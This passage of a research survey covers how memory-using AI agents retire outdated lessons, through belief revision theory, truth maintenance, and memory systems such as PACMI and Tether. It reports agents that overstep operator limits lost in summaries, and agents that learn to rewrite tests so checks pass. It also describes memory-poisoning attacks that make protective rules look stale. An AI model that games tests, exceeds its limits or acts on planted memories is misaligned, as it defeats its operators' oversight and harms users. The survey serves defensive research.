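*The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested whether the loss of such instructions causes the harm. Agents received either the full context, a summary that kept the limits on what they were allowed to do, or a summary without those limits. Agents without the limits overstepped them 87% of the time, and the others never did. The test used situations that readily produce violations, so 87% isn't an everyday rate, but the comparison suggests that compaction is safe if it preserves the limits. An operator can avoid relying on the summary by enforcing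 the limits in software, for example with an email tool that can't delete anything without the user's approval.

### Who may retire a rule

An agent can reasonably retire a lesson it wrote itself, but not a rule from its operator. Ding and colleagues propose recording where each stored item came from, what gives it the authority to influence an action, and whether the agent may revise it.

On the stricter view, the agent may only propose retiring an operator's rule. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) supports this ranking with the example of an agent that learns to ask for confirmation before using external accounts. This new safety rule can override the agent's own planning habits but should rank below explicit user instructions and system policy.

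*PolicyBank* (2026) gives the agent more freedom. After each task, a separate "policy agent" compares what happened with the developer's feedback and updates a stored interpretation of the company's policy, without anyone editing the rules by hand. It might learn which cancellations qualify for an exception. This falls short of letting an agent drop rules on its own, because the developer still supplies the judgment and the entries are meant to be easy to audit.

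The main argument for giving agents more freedom is that operators rarely remove old rules, as Chakrabarti's figures on instruction files show. An agent sees every case where a rule gets in the way, and waiting for approval has drawbacks. The argument against is that an operator may have reasons the agent can't see, such as a contract or a past accident. An agent's own experience is especially uninformative about protective rules, because following them keeps it from seeing the danger.

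Successfully retiring outdated checks may make an agent worse at judging whether other checks still apply. *The Memory Trap* (2026) gave agents maintenance tasks in which the code was right and its test was outdated, so changing the test was correct. After ten such sessions, an agent's notes often contained a general rule to update the test whenever it disagreed with the code. The experiment then used 50 safeguards, such as access checks, where the code was broken and the test was right. The paper concludes that memory can cause cheating.

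The stricter view seems right for protective rules. The agent can present its evidence to the operator and keep following the rule until it gets an answer. But an operator who receives dozens of proposals a week may start approving them unread. For low-risk rules, such as those on formatting, operators could decide in advance what evidence is enough to retire a rule and let the agent move it to a recoverable archive.

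An operator's decision to retire a rule also has to reach the memory store. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examined cases in which a revoked policy allowed a harmful action that the current policy prohibited, such as one person transferring up to a million dollars. According to its description, the memory product mem0 deletes contradicted memories. In the tests, however, it kept the old text with an expiry marker when the new policy arrived directly, and didn't revoke it at all when the new policy arrived indirectly.

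### Planted evidence

An outsider who can write to something the agent reads can influence which lessons it keeps. A false notice that a security problem has been fixed could make a sound protective rule look stale. False reports that a bad method still works could keep a stale lesson in use. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) points out that this is worse for an agent with memory, because a false statement it accepts once can return in every later session that matches it.

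Such statements are hard to recognize by reading them. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) notes that they can look like ordinary facts, policies or past experiences and need not contain a command. An attack may need very few of them. According to *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), an attack published in 2024 succeeded at least 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the records poisoned.

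*The Price of Safety* (2026) groups defenses by whether they run when the agent stores a record, when it retrieves one, or just before it acts. *MemPoison* (2026) found that checks made when a record is stored can often stop records that are harmful by themselves, but miss harm that appears only when several records combine or when a later situation triggers one.

Many defenses rely on provenance, a record of where each item came from, but their effectiveness depends heavily on how they use it. *Utility Under Attack* ranked memories by a weighted sum of relevance and trust in their source, so a memory from a poor source could still rank highly if it was relevant enough. This worked in a test where most content from untrusted sources was harmless, but in another test it was statistically indistinguishable from having no defense ($p=0.80$). The paper concludes that no weight on the source made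 this kind of sum usable under the conditions it measured.

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* recommends a cap instead:

$$\text{trust}=\min(\text{trust in the source},\ \text{trust in the content}).$$

If a confident, well-written note scores 0.95 for content but its source scores 0.1, averaging the two would give it a trust score of about 0.53, while the cap limits it to the source's 0.1. According to the paper, attackers could manipulate trust scores based on content alone, but the cap resisted this.

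The agent's own summaries can hide where information came from, because a note the agent writes about a web page appears to come from the agent. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) therefore ties a memory's authority to its original source, so that rewriting the memory can't raise its authority. The paper also criticizes an earlier defense for never letting untrusted information lead to action, even when the information was legitimate. Such a defense would seriously limit an agent's ability to retire lessons, because real news of a software change often comes from outside.

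Independent confirmation can make outside information usable. If two sources each have a 5% chance of being false for unrelated reasons, the chance that both are false is 0.25%, but it stays at 5% if both copied the same web page. A-MemGuard, a defense from 2025, checks whether several of the agent's lines of reasoning agree, but *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* classifies this as another judgment based on content. For the deployment note, a login attempt on the staging server is better confirmation than a second web page, because an outsider who can post a notice usually can't control the company's server.

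Separate permissions limit what a planted statement can do if it gets through. The process that reads outside material could have permission to request a test but not to change the memory store. A second process, which never sees that material, could run the test and retire the lesson if it fails. A false notice about the login would then waste ten minutes of the company's time, and a limit on the number of tests would keep an outsider from wasting much more. To retire a protective rule, the second process should also need the operator's approval, given through a channel that outsiders can't write to.

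## Which beliefs to give up, and what depends on them

When an agent accepts that something in its memory is false, other items may have to change too. If the default login works again, the agent should stop using the old option. It may also be keeping a saved key and a long deployment timeout only because the old option needed them. Research on belief revision, which began in the 1970s, offers conditions that a reasonable change of belief should meet and methods for tracking which beliefs depend on which others.

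### The AGM theory

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published the dominant theory of belief revision in 1985, and researchers call it AGM after their initials. It represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set $K$, a set of sentences that already contains everything that follows logically from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three operations on such a set:

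- Expansion, $K+p$, adds the sentence $p$ and its consequences and removes nothing.
- Contraction, $K\div p$, removes $p$ and enough other sentences that $p$ no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, $K*p$, adds $p$ and removes whatever would contradict it.

Suppose the deployment agent believes three sentences:

1. The default login fails.
2. If the default login fails, the web service needs the old option.
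3. The web service needs the old option.

In June, the infrastructure team tells the agent that the web service doesn't need the old option. The agent has to give up sentence 1 or sentence 2 as well as sentence 3, because the first two together imply the third.

The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, splits a revision into two steps:

$$K*p=(K\div\neg p)+p.$$

To accept $p$, the agent first gives up not-$p$ and then adds $p$. Here it gives up sentence 3 and then adds the team's statement.

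For the first step, AGM uses remainders, which are the largest subsets of $K$ that don't imply the unwanted sentence. There are two here, one that keeps sentence 1 and one that keeps sentence 2. A selection function picks the best remainders, and the agent keeps the sentences that all the chosen ones share.

| Remainders chosen | What the agent believes after the revision |
|---|---|
| The one with sentence 1 | The default login fails, but the service doesn't need the old option, so sentence 2 is false |
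| The one with sentence 2 | The default login works |
| Both | Only the team's statement and its consequences |

Always choosing every remainder is far too cautious. If the agent also knew the staging server's address, it would forget that address, even though it is unrelated to the login.

Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment, which means how useful they are for inquiry and decisions. When the agent removes $p$, another belief $q$ survives only if

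$$p<(p\lor q),$$

where $<$ means "is less entrenched than." By this rule, sentence 2 survives if it is more entrenched than sentence 3. Gärdenfors would usually keep general laws over single facts because laws explain more. That would favor sentence 2, and the agent would conclude that the default login works.

The conclusion would be wrong if the team had added a third login method and left the default one broken. Both outcomes are logically consistent, so the choice between them depends on the ranking of beliefs, which AGM doesn't supply. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) notes that the theory gives little guidance on how to obtain this ranking from users, data or experts. An agent could rank a belief it checked yesterday above one it last checked in March, or it could test the default login.

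AGM's postulates are requirements that any rational revision should meet, whatever the ranking. They express the idea of minimal change, that an agent should give up no more than it must. The six basic ones are:

| Postulate | Requirement | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | The result contains everything that follows from it | An agent that keeps sentence 2 also believes that the default login works |
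| Success | The agent accepts the new sentence | It believes that the service doesn't need the old option |
| Inclusion | The agent adds nothing beyond the new sentence and what follows from it and the old beliefs | Told that the team has a second test server, it doesn't conclude that the first one is gone |
| Vacuity | If the new sentence contradicts nothing, the agent keeps all its beliefs | Told about the second test server, it keeps all three sentences |
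| Consistency | The result contains no contradiction, unless the new sentence is one | It doesn't keep both sentence 1 and sentence 2 after the team's message |
| Extensionality | Logically equivalent sentences lead to the same result | The team's exact wording doesn't matter |

Under two further postulates, learning $p$ and $q$ together should have the same effect as revising by $p$ and then adding $q$, as long as $q$ doesn't contradict the revised beliefs.

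The success rule, which requires an agent to accept any new information, is risky because the agent would also accept planted statements. Almeida and Casals describe later theories of non-prioritized revision, in which an agent may reject new information or accept only part of it. These theories suit an agent with memory better, but the agent still needs a way to judge sources.

### Whether the world changed or the agent was wrong

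Katsuno and Mendelzon (1991) distinguish revision, which is for new information about a world that has stayed the same, from update, which is for news that the world has changed.

For example, suppose an agent knows that exactly one of two scripts, A and B, works. If a colleague tests A and reports that it works, the agent can infer that B doesn't. If the colleague instead reports that A has been repaired, the agent can't infer this. A may have worked all along, in which case B is still broken, or B may have been the working script, in which case both now work.

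The difference lies in how the agent treats the possibilities. Let $[K]$ be the possible worlds that fit its beliefs, here "only A works" and "only B works." Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, gives Katsuno and Mendelzon's formula for revision, in which the agent ranks all worlds by a single order of plausibility $\preceq_K$ and keeps the most plausible ones where $p$ is true:

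$$[K*p]=\min([p],\preceq_K).$$

In an update, the agent takes each world $w$ that it considered possible, finds the worlds closest to $w$ in which $p$ is true, and collects the results:

$$[K\diamond p]=\bigcup_{w\in[K]}\min([p],\preceq_w).$$

If an agent believes that exactly one of A and B works, revising that belief with "A works" leads it to conclude that B doesn't. Updating with the same sentence also allows for the possibility that only B worked before and both work now, so the agent no longer knows whether B works.

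Whether the agent treats new information as a revision or an update determines whether an old lesson still explains past results. Suppose the deployment agent reads in June that "the default login works." If it treats this as a revision, it concludes that the default login worked in March too, and that the failure that month had another cause, such as an expired password. The note was then wrong from the start, and anything else the agent concluded from that failure may be wrong too. If it treats the sentence as an update, the note was right in March. The agent no longer uses the note to decide how to deploy, but the note still explains why the deployments in April used the old option and took five minutes longer.

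The sentence fits both readings. A release note or a dated entry in the change history could show which is correct. Without one, the agent should record that the default login works as of June and leave open whether it worked in March. Most of AGM concerns revision, while an agent with stale lessons usually needs an update. Early planning programs already performed updates. In STRIPS, from 1971, each action listed the facts to add and the facts to delete, and all other facts stayed the same.

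### What comes back with a restored lesson

AGM also has postulates for contraction, and the most disputed of them is recovery:

$$K\subseteq(K\div p)+p.$$

It requires an agent that gives up $p$ and later accepts $p$ again to regain every belief it lost in between. This often seems right. If the company returns to the old login service in July, the agent should get back the belief that "the default login fails" and the beliefs that followed from it.

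The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a counterexample to recovery. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any child. Later, a reliable source confirms that she had a child. Recovery would make the reader believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, even though the only evidence for that was the novel. This happens because a logically closed belief set also contains "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son and a daughter," and recovery requires the reader to keep that sentence.

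The same could happen with lessons. Suppose the agent learns from a log that the default login and the backup login both fail, and then discovers that the log came from another company's system. If a colleague later says that one of the two logins fails, the agent shouldn't restore its belief that both fail.

Belief bases avoid this result. A belief base is a finite list of sentences the agent actually holds, and the agent works out their consequences when it needs them. Sven Ove Hansson developed much of the theory. Recovery doesn't hold in general for belief bases, so an agent regains a derived belief only if the restored sentence and the rest of the list together imply it.

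How the agent divides up its notes affects what it loses when it gives up a belief. Suppose one entry says that the default login fails and that the old option is accepted. If the agent gives up the first claim, it has to remove the whole entry, and learning later that the default login fails again won't bring back the second claim. If the agent had written two entries, it would have kept the one about the old option.

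If the agent derives a lesson and stores it as a separate entry, a belief base treats that lesson as a belief in its own right. When the agent retires "the default login fails," the separate entry "the web service needs the old option" can stay, because it doesn't imply the retired sentence. A belief base avoids restoring too much, but it can leave a derived lesson in use after the reason for it is gone.

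Closed belief sets without recovery have problems too. One proposal, severe withdrawal, makes unrelated beliefs depend on each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a scholar who has a belief about where the car is parked and also believes that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Under severe withdrawal, giving up at least one of these beliefs would force the scholar to give up the other. Finding a satisfactory form of contraction for closed sets without recovery remains an open problem.

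### Doyle's truth maintenance system

Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system, published in 1979, stores the reasons for derived beliefs. Each belief has one or more justifications, which list the beliefs it rests on. The system labels a belief *in* if at least one of its justifications currently holds and *out* otherwise. A justification can also require that some other belief be *out*, which lets the system represent defaults.

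The table shows a small network for the deployment agent, before and after a test in June finds that the default login works.

| Belief | Justifications | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The default login fails | The log from March | In | Out |
| B. The service accepts the old option | The log from March | In | In |
| C. Deploy with the old option | A and B | In | Out |
| D. Keep the saved key for the old option | C | In | Out |
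| E. Allow 20 minutes for a deployment | C, because the old login is slow; or F | In | In |
| F. Uploads are slow | The monthly upload report | In | In |
| G. Deploy with the default login | A is out | Out | In |

The test cancels the justification for A, so A goes out. The system then follows the links from A. C needs both A and B, so it goes out, and D goes out because C was its only justification. E loses one justification but stays in because F still supports it. G comes in because A is now out. The system never has to check B or F, since neither depends on A.

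The system keeps the sentences and changes only their labels, so nothing has been lost. If the company brings back the old login service in July, the system labels A "in" again, then C and D, and labels G "out". This resembles recovery, except that each belief returns only if its recorded reasons hold.

When two beliefs contradict each other, the system traces their justifications back to the assumptions that caused the conflict, instead of undoing the most recent step. Doyle called this dependency-directed backtracking.

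Johan de Kleer's assumption-based version, from 1986, labels each belief with the smallest sets of assumptions that support it, instead of with in or out. If A, B and F are assumptions, the label of C is $\{A,B\}$ and the label of E is $\{A,B\},\{F\}$. The system also lists *nogoods*, sets of assumptions that can't all be true, such as A together with "version 5.0 of the login service is running."

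With these labels, the agent can tell which lessons hold under version 5.0 without recalculating anything. That would help while the company moves its servers over one at a time, when C is right for only some of them. But the labels could become very large, since 20 assumptions have about a million combinations. Almeida and Casals report that researchers in the 1980s tried most such systems only on small problems, though engineers used de Kleer's in a program for diagnosing faults.

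### Deleting a lesson but not what came from it

Many memory stores for language-model agents have no justifications, so deleting C does nothing to D. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, which tested an agent that stores no lessons, Wang and colleagues state this formally. Let $S^-$ be the stored lessons before a deletion, $D^-$ the ones that descend from a particular parent lesson, and $M^-$ the records of past tasks. If the agent deletes a set of lessons $R$, then

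$$S^+=S^-\setminus R,\qquad D^+=D^-\setminus R,\qquad M^+=M^-.$$

If $R$ contains only the parent, deletion leaves all the descendants and the records in place. This follows from the definition of deletion and isn't an experimental finding. An agent that tracked descendants could delete them too.

The records are harder to deal with. The March note led the agent to use the old option in April, so the April records show successful deployments with it. If the agent later reviews those records for lessons, it may write "use the old option" again, even though it has deleted the original note. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. The chance that a single round of lesson-writing draws on records influenced by a faulty lesson, and produces and stores another faulty one, is

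$$q\,\alpha\,\eta,$$

where $q$ is the chance that the agent uses such records, $\alpha$ the chance that the new lesson is then faulty, and $\eta$ the chance that the agent stores it. If these were 30%, 50% and 80%, the result would be 12%. The formula doesn't show that the old lesson caused the new one, which might have been faulty anyway.

Wang and colleagues directly compared discarding guidance after a task with storing it in four settings, and discarding it raised the agent's success by 3 to 28 points in all four. Pruning stored lessons did not reliably help. AutoRefine, a system that scores, prunes and refines its lessons, did better than an agent that only stored them in one of six settings, the same in one and worse in four. But AutoRefine also retrieves and writes its lessons differently, so pruning may not have caused the worse results.

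### PACMI: truth maintenance for agent memory

*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes its system as truth maintenance for memories written in ordinary language. The system stores memories in a graph that links each memory to the memories it supports and the decisions that used it. Each memory has one of four states: active, needs verification, historical only, or superseded.

When new evidence arrives, PACMI works as follows:

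1. A language model compares the evidence with up to six memories and classifies each relation, for example as an update, a contradiction or unrelated.
2. PACMI marks a memory that the evidence replaces as superseded.
3. It follows the links onward. A memory that the superseded one supported now needs verification, and a decision that used that memory becomes historical only.
4. When a question comes in, PACMI ranks active memories higher for questions about the present and outdated ones higher for questions about the past. A separate check looks for questions that assume a superseded fact.

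In an example adapted from STALE, a benchmark for outdated memories, the agent learns that a hotel is sold out on January 10. PACMI marks the earlier hotel record as superseded, the claim based on it as needing verification, and the resulting decision as historical only. A memory with similar wording stays active because it doesn't depend on the old record.

The test had 100 cases with six memories each and 300 questions. The table gives the share of correct answers.

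| Method | About the present | Assuming an outdated fact | About the past | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model rewrites old memories | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Linked notes, in the style of A-MEM | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| PACMI | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

PACMI made 3 errors and the linked notes made 29, a difference too large to be chance. Following the links explains little of that difference. Without that step, PACMI made 11 errors, which was not a statistically significant change from 3 ($p=0.0574$). Removing the check for outdated assumptions lowered accuracy to 0.83, below that of the linked notes, but the check requires an extra model call for each question.

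Wang and colleagues explain that the stores were too small for the links to matter much. PACMI retrieved five entries for each question, so the model usually received the new evidence alongside the affected memories and could infer the connection. The benchmark also supplied the links to PACMI but not to the competing methods, and an agent would have to find them itself.

Unlike Doyle's procedure, PACMI's downgrades a memory whenever any path leads to it from a superseded one, even if another reason still supports it. In the deployment network, it would send the 20-minute limit for verification even though slow uploads still justify that limit. The benchmark includes no such case. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) describes a system, StateGraph, that does check for other support, but acknowledges that wrong judgments about dependencies can still cause it to miss revisions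 or make unnecessary ones.

In the PACMI test's clearest result, a model that overwrote old memories correctly answered only 42% of the questions about the past, because the earlier values were gone. An agent that overwrites its March note would also be unable to explain its April deployments.

### Tether: when the cause is far from the effect

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, test a case in which links should matter more, because the failure and the affected memory aren't shown to the model together. Their agent publishes software packages and other items, each of which must first pass a check. In one simulated history, the check passes a library called grouse, which relies on a signing key through a chain of dependencies. Twenty-two sessions later, the agent receives a notice that the key has been revoked. Six sessions after that, the user asks the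 agent to publish grouse. The agent retrieves the record that grouse passed, which was true at the time, but retrieves nothing about the key.

The Tether system adds one field to each record of a check, listing the exact versions that the result depends on. Before the agent reads a passing result, Tether follows these links through the whole store without using a language model. If anything along the way has failed or has a newer version, Tether shows the result as unsettled, and the agent can run the check again.

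| Memory | Failing items published when the cause lay upstream |
|---|---|
| Separate facts | 62% |
| Mem0 | 42% |
| A-Mem | 8.9% |
| Graphiti | 8.7% |
| Tether | 0.3% |

With Tether, the agent ran 37% fewer checks than if it had checked everything. With A-Mem and Graphiti, it was fairly safe mainly because it rechecked most items, so it saved little work. An agent with separate facts still published 25% of these failing items even when it could see the entire store.

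A simpler policy that discards every passing result after any failure was as safe as Tether but needed 32% more checks. It may be a reasonable choice for a store whose links are unreliable.

Tether's result depends on recording the links at the right moment. In the main test, the user stated each dependency in the same session as the check, and Tether captured 99.8% of these dependencies. When the dependencies came up in separate sessions, the agent published between 9.4% and 22.1% of the failing items. Lessons are probably closer to the second case, because an agent often learns why something works long after recording that it works.

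### Memories without logic or sources

An AGM belief set contains infinitely many consequences, and Almeida and Casals note that exact revision is too slow for large applications in the worst case. A memory store is more like a belief base, but nobody guarantees that it is consistent. An agent with two contradictory notes just follows one of them, whereas in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction.

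Lessons are also often commands, which are neither true nor false. "Run the slow tests before merging" contradicts nothing until somebody restates it as a claim, such as "the slow tests catch bugs that the fast ones miss." The reason for a lesson is usually such a claim, but hardly any of the instructions that Chakrabarti traced came with a reason, so belief revision has few claims to revise.

A language model can try to reconstruct missing links between memories. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system that does this in two steps. The first proposes many pairs of memories that might conflict, and the second checks each pair against the original observations. Two memories don't conflict just because they share a topic. For example, a later conversation about train travel doesn't invalidate an itinerary, but a change of destination can invalidate a recommendation for the old one. Both steps rely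 on a model's judgment, so the system may miss some dependencies.

The surrounding software could instead log everything the agent read before it wrote a lesson. *MemShift* (2026) found that such a log only approximates what a derived item depends on. The agent may have read ten files and used one, or relied on something it never read, such as an assumption from the model's training.

Even when the links are right, replacing an affected lesson can go wrong. Programs that compile software also track dependencies and rebuild whatever a change affects. *MemShift* points out that this works well because the same inputs always produce the same result. But a language model that rederives a lesson from the surviving evidence may write something different, and possibly worse, so the agent should test the new lesson before using it.

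*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends keeping each claim's source, object, version and reason, along with any checks that an earlier revision left unfinished. The unfinished checks matter because one change can affect dozens of lessons. If the agent tests only five of them before the session ends, it should start the next session with a record that the others are still in doubt.

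### How well language models revise beliefs

An agent that doesn't record which beliefs support its conclusions depends on its model to detect which conclusions have lost their support. *Belief Revision* (2024) introduced an early test of whether models revise or keep a conclusion when given a new premise. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) examines what happens when a premise is withdrawn.

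In the simplest task, a model must choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority. After the model answers "B," the user withdraws the statement that B has priority. The right answer is still B, because B has the highest score. In other cases, the candidate who loses priority doesn't have the highest score, so the answer should change.

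The table gives average accuracy for ten open-weight models. The other three tasks involve tracking changing situations (bAbI) and drawing logical conclusions (FOLIO and ProofWriter).

| Task | Before the withdrawal | Answer should stay | Answer should change | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
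| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

The candidate task is the clearest, because the models always answered correctly at first. They then abandoned the right answer more than half the time when only one of the two reasons for it no longer held. Some of the written reasoning suggests this happened because, after a candidate lost priority, some models stopped considering that candidate and compared only the other two. In AGM's terms, they confused giving up a sentence with accepting its opposite.

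An agent that made this mistake with the deployment network would drop the 20-minute limit along with the old login option, which would be a false retirement. The size of the problem varied greatly between models and tasks. When the answer should have stayed the same in the candidate task, Qwen3-14B was right 17% of the time and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B was right 91% of the time. On the other three tasks, Llama-3.1-8B was right in 16% to 29% of such cases. All ten models had at most 32 billion parameters and were much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the averages are weak evidence of how the best models would perform.

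Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence helped only slightly, raising accuracy by an average of 3.2 points in cases where the answer should have stayed the same. Fine-tuning on examples of a task raised accuracy on that task by 31 to 53 points, but fine-tuning on the candidate task raised accuracy on the others by only 2 to 6 points.

Models can also make the opposite mistake. *DeltaLogic* (2026) made small changes to the premises of logic problems and found that some small models kept their old answers even when the changes called for new ones, while others switched to saying the answer was uncertain. One model mostly revised correctly but occasionally changed an answer it should have kept. Prompting an agent to change its mind more readily would therefore help in some cases and do harm in others.

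Software that stores justifications could avoid part of the difficulty. It could follow the links to find the affected lessons, as Tether does, and then give the model only the remaining evidence in a fresh context. In the candidate task, the model would then compare three scores without having to interpret a withdrawn statement.

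## Deleting, archiving, narrowing and restoring lessons

An agent can retire a lesson by deleting it, archiving it, limiting it to the situations where it still works, or replacing it with a better one. The choice matters most if the agent has misjudged the lesson or if the old conditions return. Researchers in case-based reasoning faced a similar choice in the 1990s. Their programs solved new problems by adapting the solutions to similar past ones, and the collection of solved cases kept growing.

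### Why a true lesson can still do harm

Minton (1990), in *Quantitative Results Concerning the Utility of Explanation-Based Learning*, examined what researchers call the utility problem. Minton's program, PRODIGY, learned rules that guided its search for a plan. The rules were correct, but the program had to keep checking which of them applied, and that could take longer than the rules saved. Minton valued each rule by

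$$\text{utility}=\text{average saving}\times\text{frequency of use}-\text{average cost of checking}.$$

Suppose a rule saves ten minutes in 1% of tasks but takes ten seconds to check in every task. It saves an average of six seconds per task, which is less than the time spent checking it, so the program runs faster without it. PRODIGY measured these quantities as it ran and dropped rules with negative utility.

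A language-model agent can easily search a database, but every lesson it retrieves takes up room in its context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) treats choosing what to include as a problem of making the best use of limited tokens.

An agent can also spend too much effort managing its notes. 机器之心 describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models played the video game Pokémon Red with a folder for notes. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders, with a separate file for each battle, item and character. The files went out of date as the game changed. The model then started its fourth main folder, and over the next 17 steps it created six files, deleted nine and made no move in the game. It had won one badge, the game's measure of progress.

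Claude Fable 5, a much newer model, had nine files in two folders, plus a summary file, and had won four badges. InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026) puts the older model's store at about 978,000 characters and Fable 5's at about 43,400. Fable 5 is a far stronger player, so the badges don't show how much the smaller store helped. But its policy of not recording anything the screen already displayed, such as its money and position, left it with fewer notes that could go stale.

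### Which cases a program can spare

Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering to Forget*, pointed out that deleting by utility is riskier for a case-based program than for PRODIGY. PRODIGY could still find a plan without a learned rule, though more slowly, but a case-based program that deletes its only case for a problem may be unable to solve it.

They therefore defined two sets for each case $c$ in a case base $C$:

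$$\text{Coverage}(c)=\{c'\in C:\ \text{the program can adapt } c \text{ to solve } c'\},$$

$$\text{Reachability}(c)=\{c'\in C:\ \text{the program can adapt } c' \text{ to solve } c\}.$$

The stored cases stand in for future problems, on the assumption that the future will resemble them. Smyth and Keane use the sets to distinguish four kinds of case:

- A *pivotal* case has a problem that no other case can solve.
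- An *auxiliary* case is redundant, because another case that solves its problem also covers everything else it covers, and more.
- A *support* case belongs to a group whose members cover the same problems, so the program needs only one of them.
- A *spanning* case links areas that other cases already cover, so the program needs it only if some of those cases disappear.

Footprint deletion deletes auxiliary cases first, then support cases, then spanning cases, and finally pivotal cases. Suppose the deployment agent has stored six procedures and can adapt them as follows.

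| Case | Problems it can solve | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A. Deploy the web service | A, B, E | Pivotal |
| B. Deploy to the test server | B | Auxiliary |
| C. Undo a database change | C, D | Support |
| D. Restore a deleted table | C, D | Support |
| E. Roll back the web service | C, E | Spanning |
| F. Renew the security certificate | F | Pivotal |

A can solve E because rolling back the service means deploying an older version of it. If the store has room for only three cases, the agent first deletes B, which A covers. Next it deletes D, because C solves both database problems. C is now the last of its group and the only case that can restore a table, so the agent should treat it as pivotal and delete E. The remaining cases, A, C and F, still solve all six problems. Deleting F next would leave one problem unsolved, deleting C would leave two, and deleting A would leave three.

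If the agent had deleted lessons by utility, it might have deleted F first, because the certificate needs renewing only once a year. The agent would then have had no renewal method when the certificate expired.

Smyth and Keane compared footprint deletion with two older policies, random deletion and deletion by utility. The program lost the ability to solve many problems under both older policies, and kept much more of its ability under footprint deletion. They also tested a combined policy that uses utility to choose between cases of the same kind.

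Footprint deletion doesn't find stale cases, though. Suppose A uses the old login option and the new service rejects it in June. A no longer solves any problem, including its own. But no other case solves A's problem either, so A still meets the definition of a pivotal case and the program deletes it last. Recomputing coverage wouldn't change A's place in that order. It would show that the agent now needs B and E, which may still work if they log in differently, but the agent has already deleted them because A could solve the same problems.

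An agent should therefore retire stale lessons before it uses coverage to shrink the store. Coverage is still useful when retiring lessons because it shows which tasks will be left unsolved. If A is pivotal, the agent needs to find another way to deploy.

### Four forms of retirement

The March note, *deploy with the old login option, because the default login fails*, could leave use in four ways.

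| Form | What the agent does with the note | What it can undo later |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Erases it | Nothing, unless a backup or the original log survives |
| Archiving | Moves it, with the date and reason, to a place that ordinary searches skip | A false retirement, by moving the note back |
| Narrowing | Adds "only with login service 4.2" | A wrong condition, if it kept the original wording |
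| Replacement | Writes "deploy with the default login" in its place | A bad replacement, if it kept the old version |

Archiving is usually the safest choice when the diagnosis is uncertain. If there is a 10% chance that the agent has retired a sound lesson, and relearning it would take two hours, an archived copy saves 12 minutes on average. The copy takes up almost no storage and doesn't displace current lessons in ordinary search results.

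An archive can also keep an agent from relearning faulty lessons. Wang and colleagues pointed out that an agent that deletes a faulty lesson may write it again from records of tasks in which it followed that lesson. If the archived note includes the reason for its retirement, such as "an expired password caused the March failure", the agent can check new lessons against the note.

Deletion is better than archiving when the content is dangerous or private, such as a planted instruction or a customer's password. A careless search or a faulty restore could bring back an archived copy.

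Narrowing suits overgeneralized lessons, and stale ones if the agent knows which condition changed. If the agent guesses, it may narrow the lesson too far. For example, if versions 4.1 and 4.2 had the same fault, a note limited to 4.2 wouldn't help after the company went back to 4.1.

Replacement requires more evidence than the other forms. If the old option fails, the agent learns that the note is bad advice, but not that the default login works. An agent that has tested only the old option should archive the note and leave open what to do instead. None of the four forms reverses what the agent did while following the lesson.

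Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an audit log that shows which agent and session each memory came from, and lets developers roll changes back. But according to the website i-SCOOP, archiving in Claude Managed Agents applies to a whole memory store, makes it read-only, keeps it out of new sessions and can't be reversed. An operator who expects to restore individual lessons should therefore keep retired ones in a separate folder of a live store.

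### Restoring a lesson when its conditions return

FLORA3, one of the learning programs in Widmer and Kubat's 1996 paper, was an early program that could reinstate old knowledge. It learns to classify a stream of examples and keeps a window of recent ones. It handles recurring conditions in four steps:

1. When its current description of the concept has been stable for a while, it stores a copy.
2. When the results suggest a change, it searches the stored descriptions for the one that best fits the examples in the window.
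3. It updates that description with those examples.
4. If the updated description does better than the current one, it takes over.

In tests where three artificial concepts recurred in turn, FLORA3 adjusted to a returning concept faster than a version that had to relearn it. It avoids most of the slowdown Minton identified because it searches its archive of old descriptions only when it detects a possible change. It checks an old description against recent examples before using it.

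A deployment agent could do the same. Suppose the company returns to version 4.2 of the login service in July, and the default login fails. The agent searches its archive for notes about that failure, finds the March note and tries both the old login option and the default one on the staging server. If only the old option works, it reinstates the note. If the default login fails while the service is still at version 5.0, an expired password is a more likely cause, and reinstating the note without a test would repeat the kind of mistake that makes a lesson wrong from the start.

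An agent that has recorded a condition can react sooner than FLORA3, which has to see some results first. The agent can compare the version number with its archive before the first deployment fails. However, it shouldn't reinstate a lesson just because it meets the old advice again, as the system in Yadav's experiment did.

If a change is predictable, as with the December code freeze, narrowing the lesson means the agent won't have to restore it later. Archiving is more useful for changes that might never reverse, such as a new login service. If the agent restores the same lesson a second or third time, it should look for the condition that keeps changing and add it to the lesson.

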